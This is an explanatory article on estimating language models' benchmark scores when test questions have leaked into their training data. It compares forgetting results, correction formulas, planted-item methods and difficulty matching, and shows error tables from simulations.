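The clean score can serve as the guessing rate here, which is rare, because the unseen questions come from the same pool. The contamination rate is 100% in each of the last four rows, so the corrected figure estimates how often the model answers from memory. It would badly underestimate how many of the questions the model had seen.

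The model's answers also depend on its later training. Bordt and colleagues measure training length in multiples of "Chinchilla", a guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on all the copies of the test questions between the first and second multiple, then continued with text that didn't contain them. After one more multiple, the model still did better on the questions it had seen than on unseen ones, regardless of the number of copies. After five more, it did no better, even on questions it had seen 144 times.

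Forgetting also happened in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each question partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. But forgetting seems to continue only when the training text is new. When the researchers trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting slowed and then stopped before it was complete.

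Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each training step, explains part of the forgetting. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by 1 − γλ, so after T steps at a constant learning rate, an early update's direct contribution has shrunk to (1 − γλ)^T of its original size. Forgetting in the small model was faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues use weight decay to estimate a minimum amount of forgetting in models they can't afford to train. They conclude that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten what it saw in the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B what it saw in the first 10%. They call this analysis heuristic, and what a model learns early can still influence how it learns later material.

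Early exposure also mattered least in the Hubble models. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Copies confined to the last quarter led to more memorization than copies spread over the whole of training. Bordt and colleagues instead found the largest effect for questions whose copies were spread most evenly. But the positions of their copies differed only by chance, so their comparison is a weaker test of recency than putting every copy at the end.

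A model could therefore have seen an entire benchmark early in training and still score about the same as if it had never seen it. Correcting the score requires knowing how many answers still come from memory, which may be far fewer than the number of items the model saw.

### Running the formula in reverse

Let k be the share of the benchmark that the model has seen and answers correctly from memory. Let u be its accuracy on everything else. The score is then

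A = k + (1 − k)u

and solving for u gives

u = (A − k) / (1 − k)

This is the threshold correction with k in place of the guessing rate. Memory researchers use the formula to remove lucky guesses from a score, but here it removes the memories and leaves the answers that the model worked out or guessed.

Suppose a model has seen 30% of a benchmark and answers all of it from memory, and gets 70% of the unseen items right. Its score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%, and the formula returns (0.79 − 0.30)/0.70, or 70%. This is the model's accuracy on the unseen items. The clean score also depends on c, the accuracy that the model would have had on the seen items without having seen them:

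clean score = (1 − k)u + kc

If the seen items are hard and the model would have got 40% of them right, the clean score is 0.49 + 0.12, or 61%. If they are easy and it would have got 90% right, the clean score is 0.49 + 0.27, or 76%. The formula gives 70% in both cases because A and k are the same.

The error is k(u − c), so the formula is right only if the seen items would have been as easy for the model as the unseen ones. The estimates of the contamination rate were biased for a similar reason, because an item's chance of leaking was linked to its properties. Without information about c, we know only that the clean score lies between 49% and 79%, and a larger benchmark would not narrow this range.

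If k counted only the items that the model would otherwise have got wrong, the clean score would be A − k. In the first case this k is 18%, so the clean score is 79% − 18% = 61%. But identifying those items requires knowing how the model would have done without having seen them, which is what we were trying to estimate.

Using the contamination rate as k is also a mistake when memory is weak. Suppose the model saw 30% of the items once, and this raised its accuracy on them from 70% to 73%. Its overall score is then 70.9% instead of 70%. Putting k = 0.30 into the formula gives 58%, so the correction increases the error from about one point to 12. Under the threshold model, the right value of k is the product sd, where d is now the chance that the model answers a seen item from memory. Here d is 10% and k is 3%, which gives a corrected score of 70%. A recognition test estimates a similar product,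 but with the chance of recognising an item in place of d, and the two chances may be quite different.

### Four ways to estimate the clean score

Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers "spike" their training data by planting some test items at known rates and holding others back. The planted items show how the finished model responds to items it has seen, and the held-back items show how it responds to items it hasn't. Developers can therefore measure both error rates on the model itself, instead of training reference models and assuming that their error rates carry over.

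The method needs two predictions for each item i. The first is pᵢ, the probability that the model saw the item. It comes from a membership test, whose score x the researchers convert into a probability by Platt scaling, which fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The second is cᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen the item. To estimate it, the researchers measure another language model's confidence in the right answer, using a model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They convert that confidence into the chance that the Hubble model is right with a similar curve, fitted only to answers on unseen items.

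Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered item i correctly and 0 otherwise. On a test of n items, the four estimates of the clean score are:

- **No correction:** the plain score, Σyᵢ / n.
- **Down-weighting** (inverse propensity weighting): Σ(1 − pᵢ)yᵢ / Σ(1 − pᵢ). An item counts for less the more likely it is that the model saw it.
- **Imputation:** Σcᵢ / n. This ignores the model's answers on the test and uses the predictions instead.
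- **Combined:** Σ[pᵢcᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ] / n. This relies on the prediction for items the model probably saw and on the real answer for the others.

If every pᵢ were 0 or 1 and correct, down-weighting would drop the seen items and return u, the accuracy on the unseen ones. The reverse formula would also return u if the model got every seen item right. The combined estimate would equal the full expression for the clean score, with u for the unseen items and the average prediction on the seen items as the estimate of c.

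### When the leaked questions are easy or hard

To compare the four, Wei, Li and colleagues built test sets of 500 items, 30% of which the model had seen. They took the true score for each set to be that of the matching model that had seen none of the items. They also used that model's answers for the unseen items, so that chance differences between the two training runs would not add to the errors. They set aside about half of the questions to fit the curves, drew the test sets from the rest, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

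The table below shows root-mean-square errors for MMLU in percentage points, a measure that gives large errors more weight than an ordinary average does. In the first three columns, the seen items were selected at random, with the stated number of copies of each. In the last three, the researchers chose items that were easy, medium or hard for the clean model, with 64 or 256 copies of each.

| Estimate | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
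|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Down-weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

When the leaked items are a random selection, the combined estimate cuts the error from 13.1 points to 1.8 for heavily repeated items. For items the model saw once, there is little to correct, and the combined estimate is slightly worse than the plain score.

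The correction works much less well on the hard items. With 30% of the items seen, contamination could raise the score by at most 30 points, and the uncorrected error was 29.2. The contaminated model must therefore have got almost all of the seen items right when the clean model got almost none of them. The combined estimate reduces the error to 15.4 points, which is still enough to make a mediocre model look good.

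Knowing exactly which items the model saw would not have been enough to fix this. The uncorrected error for randomly chosen items implies that the clean model got about 56% of typical items right. If it got about 3% of the hard ones right, its clean score on these test sets was about 40%. Dropping every seen item would have given 56%, which is 16 points too high.

Down-weighting did worse than that, with an error of 22.3, although the membership test separated heavily repeated items from unseen ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Seen items can all score higher than unseen ones without their estimated probabilities being close to 1 and those of unseen items close to 0. The researchers fitted the curve to items with every number of copies, including items seen once, which look much like unseen ones, and this probably kept the probabilities away from the extremes. The errors for both random and hard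 items are about what we would expect if the seen items had kept 15% of the total weight instead of none.

Imputation has the smallest error on the hard items, 10.5 points, because it uses none of the contaminated answers. The error is still large because Qwen3's confidence only roughly predicts which items are difficult for a Hubble model, so the predictions for the hardest items are too close to the average. The combined estimate has the same fault and also gives some weight to answers that the model had memorised.

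The same tendency does harm when the leaked items are easy. The clean model would have got nearly all of them right, so the leak leaves the plain score off by only half a point. The combined estimate is off by 11.2 points, because it replaces correct answers that the model didn't need help with by predictions that are too low, making the model look much worse than it is.

No estimate was the most accurate on every benchmark. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, heavy contamination raised the score by about 24 points. The combined estimate was off by 9.1 points and imputation by 1.4. On the multiple-choice version of WinoGrande with hard items, the plain score was off by 1.7 points and the combined estimate by 7.6.

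Wei, Li and colleagues also tried an older method that needs no planted items. It drops the items with the highest membership scores, using the cut-off that lowers the benchmark score most relative to the sampling error. On most benchmarks it flagged about 60% of the items, twice the true share. It did better on MMLU, with an error of 2.1 points for randomly chosen items that were repeated many times. Its error for the hard items was 15.3 points, close to the 16 points that would remain after dropping exactly the items the model had seen.

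### Ten planted questions or several hundred

Wei, Li and colleagues found that down-weighting needs only about ten planted questions per benchmark, spread over different numbers of copies. They point out that Platt scaling fits just two numbers, a and b. With heavy contamination, the familiarity scores of seen and unseen items also lie far apart, so a few examples are enough to roughly locate the boundary between them.

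Imputation needed several hundred items to match this. The number of parameters can't be the whole reason, because the version the researchers tested also used Platt scaling. A likelier explanation is that the fitted curve has to get the benchmark's average difficulty right, which it learns from the share of calibration items the model answers correctly. Copies in the training data can make a seen item unmistakable, but one right or wrong answer gives little information about a question's difficulty. If the true accuracy is 56%, the share of correct answers has a standard error of 16 points with ten items and 2.5 points with 400.

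The case for imputation is weaker when a developer has held back 400 randomly chosen items from a benchmark, because the developer could report the model's score on those items alone, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Predicting difficulty is more useful if the developer can reuse the predictions or if the benchmark contains different kinds of items that the small clean sample doesn't cover well.

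The developer may not need to plant items from the benchmark itself. Wei, Li and colleagues fitted the memory curve to planted Wikipedia passages, then used it with a simpler membership test called Min-K% to down-weight MMLU items. For heavily repeated items, the error was 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 when they fitted the curve to MMLU itself and 13.1 with no correction. With 16 copies, the Wikipedia curve gave an error of 6.9 points, slightly worse than the uncorrected 6.4. A developer could therefore plant passages once and use them for benchmarks that appear later, but this would probably help only when contamination is heavy.

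### Paraphrases and developers who won't take part

All the contamination in these simulations consists of exact copies. If a model has seen only a paraphrase of a question, a membership test based on familiar wording may give the question a low score. Both down-weighting and the combined estimate would then count the model's answer as clean.

How much this matters depends on whether training on a reworded question helps a model answer the original. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained two models on paraphrased MMLU questions and found that both did no better than chance on the original wording. But these models were trained on only 100 billion tokens of text, and even the uncontaminated 8-billion-parameter model trained on that much text got only about 28% of MMLU right. A more capable model might have gained more from the paraphrases.

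In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four finished models further on the published wording of 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models gained 25 points on those questions and 19 points on paraphrases they had never seen, so about 76% of the gain carried over (95% interval 50% to 113%).

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which is more typical. Opoku and Banahene added the questions at the end of training, when models remember them best, and used problems in which every version has the same answer. Their result still rules out the shortcut of rewording each question and treating the score on the new version as the clean score, because this would have removed only about 6 of the 25 points.

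Seeing the leaked questions may also help the models answer the rest of the benchmark. Wei, Li and colleagues count any such benefit as genuine ability and don't try to remove it. It was small or absent for most of the Hubble benchmarks. Someone who wants to know how a model would do on a different set of maths problems might prefer to remove it, but none of the four estimates can.

Planting items requires the developer's cooperation, since nobody else can add them to the training data, and developers with the most inflated scores have the least reason to take part. Some developers might still agree. Wei, Li and colleagues mention Apertus, an open model whose developers inserted marked text to study what it memorised, and suggest that companies could release their planted items to outside auditors. An auditor would also need the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial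 services don't provide.

### Matching items on difficulty

An outsider can try to deal with difficulty in another way, by comparing familiar items with equally difficult unfamiliar ones. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, outlines such a method for models whose internal activations are open to inspection. It ranks the benchmark's items by a familiarity score and compares the model's accuracy on the top quarter with its accuracy on the bottom quarter:

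inflation = accuracy on the most familiar items − accuracy on the least familiar items

The raw difference between scores on familiar and unfamiliar items is misleading because easy questions are often short and formulaic, and Braun thinks they are also more likely to recur online. Suppose a model with no memory of a benchmark gets 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right. If 80% of the familiar items are easy but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones are, the model will score 80% on the familiar items and 60% on the unfamiliar ones. The 20-point gap looks like inflation but is entirely due to difficulty.

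Braun would therefore have a panel of other models answer every item and measure its difficulty by the share that get it right. Braun would then resample both groups until they have the same mix of easy and hard items. With half of each, the model in the example scores 65% on both groups, and the false inflation disappears.

Matching resembles the imputation of Wei, Li and colleagues, since both use other models to estimate how the model would have done on an item without contamination. Matching doesn't require the developer to plant anything, but it compares the top quarter of items with the bottom quarter instead of a clean score, and the bottom quarter may also contain many seen items. If the model had seen half of the benchmark once and the AUROC were 0.56, about 57% of the top quarter and 43% of the bottom quarter would be seen items. The difference between the quarters' scores would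 then be only about a seventh of the benefit of having seen an item.

The panel must also be free of contamination, as Braun acknowledges. Suppose some hard questions leaked to everyone, so that the panel gets 90% of them right and the model being tested gets 95%. Matching would pair these questions with easy ones, on which the model gets 90% without any help, and the estimated inflation would be 5 points. If the model would have got only 40% of the leaked questions right on its own, the true inflation is 55 points. Braun suggests using models that are older than the benchmark or whose training data is known to be clean, but such models may be too weak to give much indication of how difficult a new model would find the hardest items.

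The choice of helper made a large difference in the Hubble simulations. On hard MMLU items, the combined estimate had an error of 15.4 points with Qwen3 8B, 16.4 points with Pythia 6.9B and 25.4 points with Llama 3.1. Pythia is an older model trained on a public collection of text, so its result is encouraging for anyone who wants a helper whose training data they can check. However, the Hubble models are weak by current standards, and a stronger model would need a stronger helper.

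Braun reports no results for the difficulty-matched comparison, and the familiarity score it depends on has not yet been validated. Braun's method was tested on a model whose makers had inserted questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, into its training data. It did not reliably detect contamination with either 7 or 50 copies. Until a familiarity score can identify items a model is known to have seen, matching on difficulty will mostly compare one random set of items with another.
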